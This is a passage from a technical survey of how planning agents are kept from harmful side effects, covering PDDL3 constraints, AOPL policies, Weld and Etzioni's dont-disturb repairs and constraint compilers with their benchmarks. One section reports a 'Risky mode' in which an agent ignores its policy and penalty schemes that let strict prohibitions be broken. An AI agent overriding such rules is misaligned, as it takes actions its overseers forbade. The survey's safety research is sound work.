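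Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala (2022), in *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL*, proved the general point with a similar pair of plans, and proposed constraints on the sequence of actions. They kept the names of the five PDDL3 operators. In their version φ and ψ stand for sets of actions, so "always φ" means that the plan contains only actions from φ. A ban on shredding is "always any action except shred". They added two operators:

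- always-next φ ψ: an action from ψ must come immediately after every action from φ. After unlocking the tape, for example, the next action must be to write to it or to lock it again. A plan may not end with an action from φ.
- pattern φ₁ … φₖ: the plan must contain actions from φ₁, …, φₖ in this order, possibly with others in between, such as a backup, a verification and a removal.

The same constraint name can mean different things for states and actions. Applied to a state, at-most-once allows the state to hold for one period of any length, so a plan can unlock the tape once and write to it fifty times while it is unlocked. Applied to an action, at-most-once allows the action to occur only once, so a second write is a violation even if it comes directly after the first.

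A modeller can often express a rule about actions in PDDL3 by adding atoms that record what has happened, such as shredded(f), and changing the actions to set them. Bonassi and colleagues object that somebody then has to revise the model for each new rule. They could not reformulate their constraints in PDDL3 for two of their five test domains, both of which used always-next. Their experiments used constraints to give the planner useful advice and did not test safety rules. The planner LAMA solved 152 of 160 problems with the constraints and 135 without them.

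Rules about actions also have a safety weakness because they depend on a list of names. If somebody later adds a file-deleting command with a different name, a ban on remove does not cover it. The state constraint on-tape(f) ∨ file(f) does, provided the new command's description lists the deletion. Action constraints also ignore what happened before the plan began. The rule "sometime-before remove(f) backup(f)" would force the program to back up file C again before removing it, although the tape already holds a copy.

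### Permissions with exceptions: AOPL

Organisations usually write their rules as permissions and duties, often with exceptions. Gelfond and Lobo designed a language for such rules in 2008, the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language or AOPL. Its statements have a condition that refers to the current state. An authorization states whether an action is permitted, and an obligation states whether the agent must take it or refrain from it. A strict statement has no exceptions. A defeasible one begins with "normally" and has a label, so that the author can rank it against others. A policy for the disk could look like this:

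- d₁(f): normally ¬permitted(remove(f)) if ¬on-tape(f)
- d₂(f): normally permitted(remove(f)) if temporary(f)
- prefer(d₂(f), d₁(f))

The program may not remove a file that has no copy, unless the file is temporary. Both the rule and its exception are defeasible, so a strict statement would override either one if they conflicted. In dont-disturb or PDDL3, the modeller would have to write the exception into the formula, for example as on-tape(f) ∨ file(f) ∨ temporary(f), and rewrite it for each further exception.

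AOPL distinguishes two levels of compliance with authorizations. An action is strongly compliant if the policy explicitly permits it, and weakly compliant if the policy does not forbid it. The policy above does not mention backup(A), so that action is only weakly compliant. If the administrator requires strong compliance, the program can't make backups until somebody adds a rule permitting them.

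Unlike dont-disturb constraints, AOPL policies can contradict themselves. *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies* (Inclezan, 2023) discusses an example from Gelfond and Lobo in which a military officer may not command a mission that he authorised, but a colonel may. If both rules are strict, the policy becomes inconsistent as soon as a colonel authorises a mission. Gelfond and Lobo assumed that the rules were meant to be defeasible and gave the colonel's rule priority. Inclezan objects that this leaves the decision to a knowledge engineer who may know less about the subject than the person who wrote the policy. Her program instead shows the policy's author the two conflicting sentences. It also reports conflicting defeasible rules with no ranking between them, and situations that no rule covers. A policy can also both oblige and forbid the same action,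 for example when a superior orders the officer to command the mission he authorised. AOPL has no rule for resolving this.

A "strict" rule is one without exceptions, but AOPL only classifies actions as compliant or not, so a planner still needs instructions for what to do with the result. In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, Tummala and Inclezan (2025) describe a Safe and a Normal mode, which both exclude prohibited actions, and a Risky mode, which originally ignored the policy and looked for the shortest plan. They then attached penalties to the rules, so that an agent that has to break a rule picks the least serious violation. In this kind of system, a strict prohibition can act as a soft constraint. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) states explicitly that breaking a strict rule incurs a penalty but does not exclude the plan.

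AOPL is also less suited to rules about the order of events, because its conditions refer to one state at a time. *APIA* (2021), which describes an agent architecture that uses AOPL, notes that the language does not define what it means for a whole series of states to comply with an obligation.

### Choosing a form and avoiding common mistakes

The choice depends mainly on whether a violation can do harm before the plan reverses it. Leaving a file uncompressed for a few minutes does no damage, so restore or an "at end" preference is enough. If a private file is readable for a few minutes, someone may copy it, and a check of the last state would miss this. For rules like that, and for anything irreversible, the modeller needs dont-disturb or always.

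Dont-disturb is a safer default than the absolute rule for a program that works in surroundings it did not create, where some violations nearly always exist already. The absolute rule is better when a violation at the start should stop all work, such as when a robot must not move while a person is inside its cage. Rules about states are better than rules about actions wherever the harm shows in the state. A weighted preference makes sense only if somebody can say how much of one thing they would give up for another.

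Many mistakes come from putting "for every" in the wrong place. In PDDL3, (forall (?f) (preference kept …)) creates a separate preference for each file, so losing A and B counts as two violations. Writing (preference kept (forall (?f) …)) creates only one preference, so a plan that loses one file can lose all the others without further penalty. The same mistake is worse with dont-disturb. Each file has its own instance if f is a free variable, but writing ∀f inside the formula produces a single instance for all the files. If even one file is already lost at the start, that instance is false and none of the files is protected.

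The order also matters with "sometime". "For every file, sometime the tape holds it" is weaker than "sometime the tape holds every file", because a tape drive that overwrites each backup with the next can satisfy the first but not the second.

That drive also shows why `sometime-before` is a poor way to protect data. A modeller might require that a file leaves the disk only after the tape has held a copy. The plan `backup(A)`, `backup(B)`, `remove(A)`, `remove(B)` meets this condition for both files, because the tape held A after the first step, but that copy is gone by the time the program removes A. The modeller needs to require `on-tape(f) ∨ file(f)` in every state instead. Like `always`, `sometime-before` also can't accommodate existing violations. If a file is already off the disk when the plan begins, the problem is unsolvable, because there is no earlier state in which the tape could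 have held a copy.

Joining two rules with "and" inside one dont-disturb constraint weakens both. Suppose the formula is private(f) ∧ on-tape(f), and a private file has no copy on tape. The conjunction is false at the start, so the program is free to publish the file. Two separate constraints would have prevented this. Weld and Etzioni make the same mistake when they write that dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)) forbids any change to P. The conjunction is false in every initial state, so by their own definition the constraint forbids nothing. Forbidding any change to P requires both dont-disturb(P(x)) and dont-disturb(¬P(x)).

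A common mistake with preferences is to choose too small a weight. If losing a file carries a penalty of 10 and the backup takes 15 minutes of tape time at a penalty of 1 per minute, the best plan by that metric is to lose the file. Gerevini and Long warn that a weight has to exceed any penalty it might compete with, and that the modeller may have no way of knowing how large that penalty can get.

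## Making the planner test each action it adds

Partial-order planners have no definite state between two steps, so Weld and Etzioni have the planner test each action's effects against every constraint before adding the action to the plan. If an effect could cause a violation, the planner must either add something that prevents the violation or leave the action out.

### How UCPOP builds a plan

Their main example of such a planner was UCPOP, which Weld had developed two years earlier. Penberthy and Weld, in *UCPOP* (1992), described how it works with actions that have conditional and universally quantified effects. An unfinished plan consists of actions, ordering constraints, causal links and bindings. The bindings record what the planner has settled about variables, such as ?x = A or ?x ≠ B. The planner also keeps a list of open subgoals, which are conditions that some action in the plan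 needs and that have no supplier yet. At first the list contains only the parts of the goal. UCPOP then repeats these steps:

1. Take an open subgoal from the list. If there are none left, the plan is finished.
2. Choose an effect that supplies the subgoal. It can belong to an action already in the plan, including the dummy start action, or to a new one. Record a causal link and place the supplier before the action that needs the condition.
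3. If the supplier is new, add its preconditions to the list. If the chosen effect is conditional, add its condition too.
4. Look for threats to the causal links and resolve each of them.

The planner can resolve a threat by ordering the threatening action before the link's supplier or after its consumer. If the threat depends on the value of a variable, the planner can add a binding that rules that value out. If the harmful effect is conditional, it can add the subgoal that the condition is false. The choices in steps 2 and 4 may lead to dead ends, so the planner must be able to backtrack over them.

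Penberthy and Weld's example of a conditional threat comes from Pednault. A dictionary and a briefcase with a paycheck inside are at home. The goal is to have the briefcase and the dictionary at the office and the paycheck at home. The paycheck is already at home, so UCPOP links that part of the goal to the start. Moving the briefcase threatens this link because it also moves whatever is inside. Reordering can't remove the threat, since the move can't come before the start or after the finish. UCPOP therefore adds the subgoal that the paycheck is not in the briefcase, and takes it out before the move. Planning took 0.67 seconds and 11 partial plans on an IBM workstation.

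Penberthy and Weld proved that UCPOP is sound, meaning that every plan it returns reaches the goal, and complete, meaning that with a suitable search strategy it finds a plan whenever one exists. Neither property guarantees that the files on the disk are safe, because a causal link protects only what the plan needs. UCPOP would return the plan of remove(A) and remove(B), which has no threats as UCPOP defines them.

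### The violation function

Weld and Etzioni added a test to step 2. When the planner is about to add a new action, it goes through every effect E of the action and every constraint dont-disturb(C), and computes violation(E, C). The result is one of the following:

- False, if E cannot break C
- True, if E always breaks C
- a formula R, if E breaks C only when R is true after the action

The action remove(A) has the effect ¬file(A), and the administrator's constraint is on-tape(f) ∨ file(f). The effect concerns file A, so the relevant instance is on-tape(A) ∨ file(A). Once file(A) is false, the instance depends entirely on the tape, and it is false if the tape holds no copy:

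violation(¬file(A), on-tape(A) ∨ file(A)) = ¬on-tape(A)

For longer constraints, it helps to write C as clauses joined by "and", each made of literals joined by "or". An effect can make a clause false only if the clause contains the opposite literal and all its other literals are false. R is true if an effect makes at least one clause false.

| Effect | Constraint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ¬file(A) | on-tape(A) ∨ file(A) | ¬on-tape(A) |
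| on-tape(A) | on-tape(A) ∨ file(A) | False |
| ¬file(A) | on-tape(A) ∨ file(A) ∨ in-cloud(A) | ¬on-tape(A) ∧ ¬in-cloud(A) |
| holding(gun) | ¬holding(gun) | True |
| ¬p | (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r) | ¬q ∨ ¬r |

The calculation takes little time and uses only the effect and the constraint, so it works in a plan without definite states. For the same reason, the result for removing C is ¬on-tape(C), even though the tape already holds a copy of C. The function returns the condition for a violation, and the planner still has to make sure that this condition is false when the action runs.

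### Four repairs

If the result is anything other than False, the planner needs one of four repairs:

| Repair | When it applies | New subgoal | When the subgoal must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disavow | E was already true in the initial state | none | – |
| Confront | E occurs only if a condition S holds | ¬S | when the action begins |
| Evade | the planner can ensure that R is false after the action | ¬R, regressed through the action | ¬R right after the action, its regressed form right before |
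| Refuse | always | none, because the planner drops the action | – |

Disavowal is for effects that change nothing compared with the start, such as making Gore's .plan file readable when it already was.

Confrontation handles a constraint the same way UCPOP handles the paycheck. The planner keeps the action but uses it only in circumstances where it does not have the harmful effect.

Evasion allows the effect and relies on something else to keep the constraint true. What matters is that R is false after the action, but the planner can only give an action conditions that must hold before it. It therefore uses regression to work out the earlier condition. For a single atom p and an action a, the rule is

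regress(p, a) = γ⁺ ∨ (p ∧ ¬γ⁻)

where γ⁺ is the condition under which a makes p true, and γ⁻ is the condition under which a makes it false. In words, p is true afterwards if the action makes it true, or if it was true before and the action leaves it alone. Removing a file from the disk has no effect on the tape, so regressing on-tape(A) through remove(A) gives on-tape(A) again.

Regression matters more when an action has several effects. The command archive(f) moves a file from disk to tape in one step. The test returns ¬on-tape(f) for the deletion, but the same command puts f on the tape, so the regressed subgoal is always true and the planner has nothing to add. Suppose instead that purge(f) deletes f from the disk and, if the tape is writable, from the tape too. To evade the violation, the planner must ensure that the tape holds f and is write-protected when purge(f) begins.

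When the planner refuses an action, it backtracks and looks for another way to achieve the subgoal. It has to reject the administrator's order only if all the other ways fail too.

An effect may have more than one possible repair, and the first one the planner tries may not lead to a plan. To avoid missing plans, the planner has to treat the choice of repair as another point it can backtrack to.

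### A safe plan for the disk

In the disk example, UCPOP starts with two open subgoals, ¬file(A) and ¬file(B). It deals with file A as follows:

| Open subgoal | Supplier | Result of the test | New subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬file(A), for the finish | new action remove(A) | ¬on-tape(A) | file(A) and on-tape(A) |
| file(A), for remove(A) | start | no new action to test | none |
| on-tape(A), for remove(A) | new action backup(A) | False | file(A) |
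| file(A), for backup(A) | start | no new action to test | none |

Only the first row needs a repair. Disavowal fails because A starts on the disk, so ¬file(A) is a change. Confrontation fails because remove(A) deletes the file unconditionally. The planner can then only refuse the action or evade the violation, and it evades because no other action gets A off the disk. It adds on-tape(A) as a subgoal that must hold when remove(A) begins, and backup(A) achieves it. Weld and Etzioni work through the same steps with a file called paper.tex.

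The causal link from backup(A) to remove(A) puts the two actions in the right order, and the planner treats B the same way. One sequence that the finished plan allows is

backup(A), remove(A), backup(B), remove(B)

The constraint holds in this sequence and in the five others that the plan allows.

The test also works together with UCPOP's ordinary threat detection. Suppose again that each backup overwrites the previous one, and that this time the action descriptions say so. Then backup(B) also has the effect ¬on-tape(A), for which the test returns ¬file(A). A must therefore still be on the disk after backup(B), so backup(B) must come before remove(A). Because backup(B) also threatens the link from backup(A) to remove(A), it must come before backup(A) as well. By the same reasoning, backup(A) must come before backup(B), which is a contradiction, so the planner drops this attempt. More backups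 would not help, although a partial-order planner may keep trying them forever.

### Confronting a conditional effect

Suppose the program can move files between directories but can delete them only with clear(d), which empties a whole directory. The directory `old` contains A and C, while B is somewhere else. The administrator wants C off the disk.

The planner considers clear(old) because it would delete C. The command's quantified effect amounts to one conditional effect for each file, in(f,old) ▷ ¬file(f), and the planner has to deal with each of them:

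| File | Repair | Subgoal | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | evade | on-tape(C) | start |
| A | confront | ¬in(A,old) | new action that moves A to another directory |
| B | confront | ¬in(B,old) | start |

The planner can't confront the effect on C, because the plan needs that effect and UCPOP has already added `in(C,old)` as a subgoal to bring it about. For A, the planner adds the opposite condition, that A is not in `old` when the command runs. The resulting two-step plan moves A to another directory and then clears `old`.

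The causal link from the move to clear(old) prevents other actions in the plan from undoing the new condition. If another action put A back in `old`, UCPOP would treat that action as a threat and place it before the move or after clear(old).

Evasion would also have worked for A. The program could back up A and let clear(old) delete it from the disk. Both plans satisfy the constraint and the goal, but this one removes A from where its owner put it. The constraint does not rank the two plans, so the result depends on which repair the planner tries first.

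### Does the test catch every violation?

Suppose an instance of a constraint is true at the start and first becomes false after some action. That action must have an effect for which R is true right after the action. If the planner confronted the effect, the effect does not occur. If it evaded the violation, R is false. If it refused the action, the action is not in the plan. So each of these three repairs prevents the violation.

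Disavowal, as Weld and Etzioni state it, lets the planner ignore an effect that was already true in the initial state. This is correct when the effect alone breaks the constraint, because the constraint was then already false. It can go wrong when the constraint can be satisfied another way despite the effect, as the constraint on files can.

Suppose that the tape holds only file D, which is not on the disk, and that each backup overwrites the previous one. The administrator wants a tape copy of B and doesn't want D on the disk at the end. Since backup(B) would destroy the only copy of D, the planner evades the violation by first retrieving D to the disk. D then has to be removed from the disk, so the planner considers remove(D). The effect of remove(D), ¬file(D), was true at the start, so the planner disavows it. The resulting plan is to retrieve D, back up B and remove D. It leaves D on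 neither the disk nor the tape, although the instance on-tape(D) ∨ file(D) was true at the start.

The rule can also be too strict. The constraint dont-disturb(private(f) ∧ on-tape(f)) allows the program to publish a private file that has no tape copy. But "f is not private" was not true at the start, so the planner cannot disavow the effect and must reject the action.

Both problems disappear if the planner checks whether the instance of the constraint was false at the start, instead of whether the effect was true. Weld and Etzioni use that check for restore constraints, which they leave to a second planning phase.

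### Why safe planning remains ordinary planning

A repair either gives the planner a new subgoal or removes one of its options. UCPOP handles a subgoal from a repair exactly like a precondition. It looks for a supplier, records a link and protects the link from threats. The finished plan doesn't show whether on-tape(A) came from a constraint or from the description of remove(A). Weld and Etzioni concluded that safe planning can be formulated as a standard planning problem.

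However, the subgoals can be more complicated than the ones in the 1992 proofs. If a constraint also accepts a copy in the cloud, the planner can evade the loss of A with

on-tape(A) ∨ in-cloud(A)

This subgoal contains an "or", so the planner has to choose which side to achieve. Penberthy and Weld's program handled such preconditions, but their proofs of soundness and completeness did not cover them.

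### Unbound variables

UCPOP puts off decisions until it has to make them. If the goal is to delete any log file, the planner can add remove(?x) and choose the value of ?x later. Weld and Etzioni note in a footnote that violation may then return a condition that is too cautious, and that the planner would still be safe but might no longer be complete.

Suppose a constraint protects one log file, dont-disturb(file(audit)). The effect of remove(?x) is ¬file(?x), which breaks the constraint only if ?x turns out to be `audit`. If the function returns True as a precaution, the planner refuses the action, even though removing any other log would be safe. If remove is the only way to delete a file, the planner then reports that no safe plan exists.

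A function that accounted for every possible value would avoid this, but Weld and Etzioni believed it would take exponential time in the worst case. Variables in a universally quantified effect are not a problem, because the planner does not choose their values.

A planner could ground all the actions first, so that ?x never occurs, but it would then have to handle the large number of copies. It could also use UCPOP's method for threats and add the binding ?x ≠ audit, which none of the four repairs does. Adding the binding would solve the problem in this example, but with many variables and protected objects the planner would have to search through many combinations of bindings, so some of the extra work would probably return in another form.

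### From the paper to the Softbot

The 1994 paper analyses how the method should perform but reports no experiments, so it does not show how often a planner would need each repair or how many usable plans the caution about variables would rule out.

Weld and Etzioni could have tried this in their Internet Softbot, which used a planner to choose its actions. It carried out people's requests by running Unix commands and using Internet services. In *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1994) repeated the disk example and argued that a sound planner isn't enough, because many plans can reach the same goal with different side effects. They wanted a softbot to be safe, tidy, thrifty with valuable resources, and vigilant about human actions with unintended consequences. But they described their ideas for achieving this as "preliminary and as yet unimplemented".

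A year later, in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1995) listed the main parts of the Softbot's code: a task manager, a planner called XII, a database of what the program had observed, and descriptions of Internet services and commands. They did not list a safety check. Users could order the Softbot to keep the files in an archive directory compressed, but that was a goal and did not restrict how the program carried out other orders. Etzioni and Weld wrote that an agent should be collaborative, which they defined partly as being able to refuse some requests, but they called the Softbot's collaborative abilities rudimentary.

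XII extended UCPOP to planning with incomplete information about the initial state, and it carried out some actions to gather information before it finished planning. The 1994 test would have needed changes to work in XII, because disavowal depends on what was true in the initial state, and XII would often have lacked that information, such as whether a file already had a copy somewhere. It could have treated every unknown case as one to protect, but it would then have refused some harmless actions.

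## Rewriting constraints as preconditions and effects

Weld and Etzioni built their safety test into the planner, so using it in another planner means changing that planner's code. The repairs also work on causal links and open subgoals, which most current planners lack because they search forward through states. A forward planner could evaluate the constraints in every new state, but its heuristic would be computed without them and would keep guiding the search towards unsafe plans.

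Most current systems therefore change the problem instead of the planner. A compiler adds preconditions, effects and goals to the problem description until the constraints are redundant, and an ordinary planner solves the result. The heuristic can then take the constraints into account, because they are now part of the actions. Bonassi and colleagues, who wrote the compiler TCORE, see modularity as the main advantage, since the same compiler can be used with better planners as they are released. They concede that a planner designed for constraints can tailor its search and heuristic to them.

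### Regression

A constraint has to hold after an action, but a planner tests preconditions before it, so the compiler needs regression to turn the constraint into a precondition. The rule that evasion uses for single atoms extends to whole formulas. *Regression for Classical and Nondeterministic Planning* (Rintanen, 2008) gives this extension for actions with conditional effects.

To regress a formula φ through an action a, replace every atom p in φ with

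γ⁺ ∨ (p ∧ ¬γ⁻)

where γ⁺ and γ⁻ are again the conditions under which a makes p true and false. Each joins with "or" the conditions of all the effects of a that make that change. An effect without a condition contributes "true", and if a has no such effect, the result is "false".

If the action is possible in a state, the resulting formula R(φ, a) is true in that state exactly when φ is true in the next state. Rintanen proved this by induction on the structure of φ.

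The administrator's constraint for file A is on-tape(A) ∨ file(A). The action remove(A) makes file(A) false unconditionally and does nothing to the tape, so the two atoms become

- on-tape(A): false ∨ (on-tape(A) ∧ ¬false) = on-tape(A)
- file(A): false ∨ (file(A) ∧ ¬true) = false

and therefore

R(on-tape(A) ∨ file(A), remove(A)) = on-tape(A)

The compiler adds this formula to the precondition of remove(A), and an ordinary planner then finds the safe plan.

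A careful modeller could have written that precondition by hand, so the calculation is more useful for actions that nobody suspects of violating a constraint. If each backup overwrites the previous one, and the action description includes this effect, backup(A) makes on-tape(B) and on-tape(C) false, and regression adds the preconditions file(B) and file(C). The program can then back up A and remove it, but it can't back up B afterwards, because that would destroy the only copy of A. No plan reaches the goal, and a forward planner that records the states it has visited can prove this, because the number of states is finite.

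For the command clear(d), which deletes every file in directory d, the constraint on file f regresses to

on-tape(f) ∨ (file(f) ∧ ¬in(f,d))

Weld and Etzioni's planner adds the subgoal that the tape holds a copy when it evades a violation, and the subgoal that the file is on the disk but not in the directory when it confronts one. A compiled problem joins these two conditions with an "or", so the planner no longer needs separate repairs and instead chooses which condition to make true.

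Rintanen also covered actions with several possible outcomes. The formula must then hold after every outcome, so the regressed formula is the conjunction of the regressions through each one. Suppose archive(f) always deletes f from the disk but sometimes fails to write the copy. The constraint regresses to "true" if the write succeeds and to on-tape(f) if it fails. The program may therefore archive a file only if the tape already holds a copy. The compilers described below assume that each action has one outcome.

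Regression can also show that a constraint is redundant. If φ is true at the start and no action can make it false, every plan satisfies "always φ". Rintanen's algorithm looks for such formulas, though in practice only for disjunctions of two or three literals.

### TCORE, operator by operator

TCORE grounds the problem, then processes every action-constraint pair. No later action can repair a violated always, at-most-once or sometime-before constraint, so TCORE adds preconditions that prevent the violation. An unmet sometime or sometime-after constraint may still be met later, so TCORE turns it into an additional goal.

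Some constraints depend on earlier states, which the current state does not record. TCORE adds monitoring atoms for these constraints. The atom seen(φ) is true once φ has been true in some state, and hold(c) is true if the plan so far satisfies constraint c.

| Constraint | New precondition of action a | New conditional effects of a | New goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| always φ | R(φ, a) | none | none |
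| at-most-once φ | ¬(seen(φ) ∧ ¬φ ∧ R(φ, a)) | R(φ, a) ▷ seen(φ) | none |
| sometime-before φ ψ | R(φ, a) → seen(ψ) | R(ψ, a) ▷ seen(ψ) | none |
| sometime φ | none | R(φ, a) ▷ hold(c) | hold(c) |
| sometime-after φ ψ | none | R(ψ, a) ▷ hold(c); R(φ, a) ∧ ¬R(ψ, a) ▷ ¬hold(c) | hold(c) |

A planner can enforce an always constraint without remembering earlier states, because if φ has been true until now, only the next action can make it false. The same approach works for dont-disturb, Weld and Etzioni's hard constraint. Once a small program has marked each file f that is safe at the start with protected(f), enforcing the constraint needs only preconditions.

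Suppose the tape is allowed to be writable (φ) during only one period. While the program is writing, φ stays true and the new precondition has no effect. Once the program locks the tape, φ is false and seen(φ) is true, so the precondition rules out unlocking it again.

If the disk may be empty only after somebody has approved it, any removal that would empty the disk needs seen(approved) as a precondition. The planner evaluates preconditions in the state before the action, so a single action cannot both grant the approval and empty the disk. This matches PDDL3, which requires the approval to come in an earlier state.

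By contrast, when a rule requires an alert after a private file is published, publishing makes hold(c) false and the alert makes it true again. The plan can't end while hold(c) is false, but the planner can still publish the file and then explore thousands of states in which it can no longer send an alert.

TCORE sets the monitoring atoms to match the initial state. It adds no precondition or effect to an action when regressing the formula through that action leaves the formula unchanged. For example, removing A does not affect the constraint for B, so remove(A) gets no precondition about B. TCORE adds at most one atom per constraint and no actions, so any plan for the rewritten problem is also a plan for the original, with the same actions in the same order.

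### Compilers that build automata

Linear temporal logic (LTL) allows operators to be nested, which PDDL3 bans, and compilers for LTL usually translate its formulas into automata. Zaman and Neary (2026) describe the standard construction in *When Automata Meet Streams*. An automaton has a finite number of internal states. It reads the plan's states in order and updates its internal state after each one. The plan satisfies the formula if the automaton ends in an accepting state.

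The automaton for the approval rule needs only three internal states: waiting, approved and violated. It begins in "waiting". If it reads a state in which the disk is empty, it moves to "violated" and stays there. If somebody approves first, it moves to "approved", and after that the disk may be empty. The compiler adds atoms to represent the internal states, and effects to update those atoms. TCORE achieves the same with the single atom seen(approved).

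In the worst case, the automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Baier and McIlraith's 2006 compiler, which Mantenoglou and colleagues call LTL-C, uses a different type of automaton that can still grow exponentially. Torres and Baier's 2015 translation is polynomial, but it inserts extra actions between the real ones to keep the automata up to date.

### The test on 416 problems

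Bonassi and colleagues compared TCORE with both of these compilers and with three planners that handle PDDL3 constraints natively. They took problems with preferences from the 2006 competition, ran several planners on them, and turned the preferences that a good plan satisfied into hard constraints, so every problem had a solution. They ran the planner LAMA on all the compiled problems, with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory.

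| Problems solved by | Rover (of 94) | Trucks (of 79) | Openstack (of 90) | Storage (of 55) | TPP (of 98) | All (of 416) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCORE | 92 | 78 | 88 | 31 | 22 | 311 |
| LTL-C | 35 | 41 | 78 | 23 | 58 | 235 |
| Torres and Baier's compiler | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 19 |
| OPTIC (native) | 33 | 67 | 89 | 30 | 9 | 228 |
| MIPS-XXL (native) | 11 | 29 | 89 | 13 | 1 | 143 |
| SGPlan (native) | 0 | 35 | 0 | 14 | 1 | 50 |

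TCORE solved the most problems overall. The best automaton compiler solved 235, and the best native planner, OPTIC, solved 228. The native planners did well where all the constraints forbid something, as in Openstack, and poorly where constraints impose intermediate goals. OPTIC was generally faster than TCORE, which spends time on compilation, but OPTIC ran out of time on many problems that TCORE solved.

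In TPP, where a buyer collects goods from several markets, TCORE failed on most problems. It grounds the actions before compiling the constraints, and on several of these problems it did not finish grounding. LTL-C works directly on the action schemas and solved 58. Without TPP, TCORE has a much larger lead, solving 289 of 318 problems, compared with 219 for OPTIC and 177 for LTL-C.

Every problem in the test was solvable, so the test does not measure how well any of these systems recognises that no acceptable plan exists, even though safety constraints often rule out every plan.

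TCORE's advantage persists when the planner has to find an optimal plan. Bonassi, Scala and Gerevini (2022), in *Planning with PDDL3 Qualitative Constraints for Cost-Optimal Solutions Through Compilation*, ran the same problems with two optimal planners. With the better one, SYM-K, TCORE solved 277 problems, only 34 fewer than with LAMA, which accepts any plan. They suggest that many of these problems are difficult because of the constraints, not because the planner has to prove a plan optimal. At best, LTL-C solved 83 problems and Torres and Baier's compiler solved 13.

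The exponential compiler, LTL-C, beat the polynomial one with both planners. Bonassi and colleagues say this is because PDDL3 constraints have a simple form that does not trigger the exponential growth. That can't be the whole explanation, because LTL-C still produced about 156,000 effects per Rover problem, compared with 3,200 for the polynomial translation and 900 for TCORE. The polynomial translation adds actions that make every plan longer, which probably hurts the search more than a large description does.

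### Compiling without grounding

Mantenoglou and colleagues wrote two compilers that keep the variables in action schemas. One of them, LiftedTCORE, follows TCORE but regresses formulas through these schemas. When an effect could match an atom in the constraint, the compiler adds a condition stating which values the variables must have for the two to match.

Suppose the constraint is "always file(audit)", which protects a single log file. The schema remove(x) makes file(x) false, and this is the protected atom if x = audit. The regressed formula is

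file(audit) ∧ x ≠ audit

and the program may remove anything except the log. This is the binding that none of Weld and Etzioni's four repairs could add. For clear(d), whose effect applies to every file, the compiler substitutes `audit` for the quantified variable and gets file(audit) ∧ ¬in(audit,d).

Their other compiler, the Lifted Constraint Compiler (LCC), does not use regression. For "always φ", it adds φ to the precondition of every action. An action can still violate the constraint, but no action can then be applied in the resulting state. This would not catch a violation by the plan's last action, so LCC adds an action called `fin`, which also has φ as a precondition and must come at the end of every complete plan.

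In the disk example, LiftedTCORE makes remove(A) impossible until the tape holds a copy. With LCC, the planner may remove A first, but it then reaches a state where no action is possible, not even `fin`, and has to backtrack. Finished plans are safe with either compiler. LCC's delay in detecting the violation would matter in a system like the Softbot's planner XII, which carried out some actions before it had finished planning. Such a system could delete the file and detect the violation only at the next step.

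LCC is the faster compiler. It works out one list of preconditions and effects and attaches the same list to every action, which takes time

O(nₐ + n_c)

for nₐ actions and n_c constraints. This bound counts attaching the whole list as one operation. LiftedTCORE treats each pair of action and constraint separately, and its bound is

O(n_c · n_fᵇ + nₐ · n_c · n_f² · n_k)

where n_f is the number of atoms, n_k the largest number of arguments an atom can have, and b a limit on how deeply the constraints nest quantifiers. The first term is the cost of evaluating the constraints in the initial state. Without a limit on nesting, that step alone is PSPACE-complete, although constraints in practice rarely nest quantifiers deeply. The second term is the cost of the regressions.

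### Why smaller descriptions did not speed up planning

Mantenoglou and colleagues measured the overhead of grounding on 280 problems from seven domains of the 2023 competition. Half of the problems have quantified constraints. For each problem, their generator computed a shortest plan and then looked for a constraint that this plan violated, so that the planner had to find a longer plan. LAMA again solved the compiled problems.

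| | TCORE | LiftedTCORE | LCC | LTL-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 280) | 245 | 238 | 246 | 158 |
| Average number of actions | about 21,000 | 7 | 8 | – |
| Average number of effects | about 95,000 | about 60 | about 65 | – |
| Compilation time without quantifiers | 4.5 s | 0.02 s | 0.003 s | – |
| Compilation time with quantifiers | 6.0 s | 0.08 s | 0.003 s | – |

LTL-C did not support the quantified effects in two of the domains, which explains most of the gap between it and the others in the table. On the 200 problems it could handle, LTL-C solved 158, LiftedTCORE solved 165, and TCORE and LCC each solved 173.

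The lifted compilers produced descriptions thousands of times smaller, but this made almost no difference to the number of problems solved. LAMA grounds whatever it receives, so they only postponed the grounding. They also saved just a few seconds of compilation out of a 30-minute limit. The competition's organisers had designed the domains for planners that ground, which favoured TCORE.

The form of the new preconditions matters as well. Lifted regression of the full constraint ∀f (on-tape(f) ∨ file(f)) through remove(x) gives

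∀f (on-tape(f) ∨ (file(f) ∧ f ≠ x))

This condition is equivalent to on-tape(x) as long as the constraint holds before the removal, but the definition of lifted regression does not include that simplification. The planner therefore receives a condition about every file, even though the removal affects only one. In the problems with quantifiers, the largest formula that LiftedTCORE added had 26 atoms on average, compared with 18 for LCC.

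Foreseeing violations helped the search. In the Recharging domain without quantifiers, LAMA expanded about 1,600 states when LiftedTCORE had rewritten the constraints and 9,300 when LCC had, although in a few domains it expanded fewer with LCC. LAMA planned faster with LiftedTCORE on 161 of the 234 problems it solved with both.

Planners that don't ground would benefit more from the small descriptions. Mantenoglou and colleagues expect the advantage to grow as these planners get better at handling the complex preconditions and conditional effects that both compilers produce.

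The reported statistics list 280 constraints for the 280 problems, which suggests that a typical problem had only one. The results are very different with many constraints. On the 2021 problems, some of which have hundreds, TCORE solved 227, LTL-C 161, LCC 49 and LiftedTCORE 39, excluding Openstack. Neither lifted compiler could run on the Storage domain because of a software incompatibility, but TCORE still solved the most problems without that domain, with 194. Even in TPP, where TCORE had failed because of grounding, LCC solved only 8 problems and LiftedTCORE none.

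A lifted compiler has to change a schema for every constraint that any of its instances could affect. If 500 files each have their own constraint, the schema remove(x) gets 500 new conditions, one for each file that x could be. After grounding, remove(A) needs only the condition for A. LAMA often ran out of memory on the lifted versions before the search began. LTL-C did better because it defines parts of the formulas as derived predicates, which keeps the action descriptions simpler.

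### Numbers and deadlines

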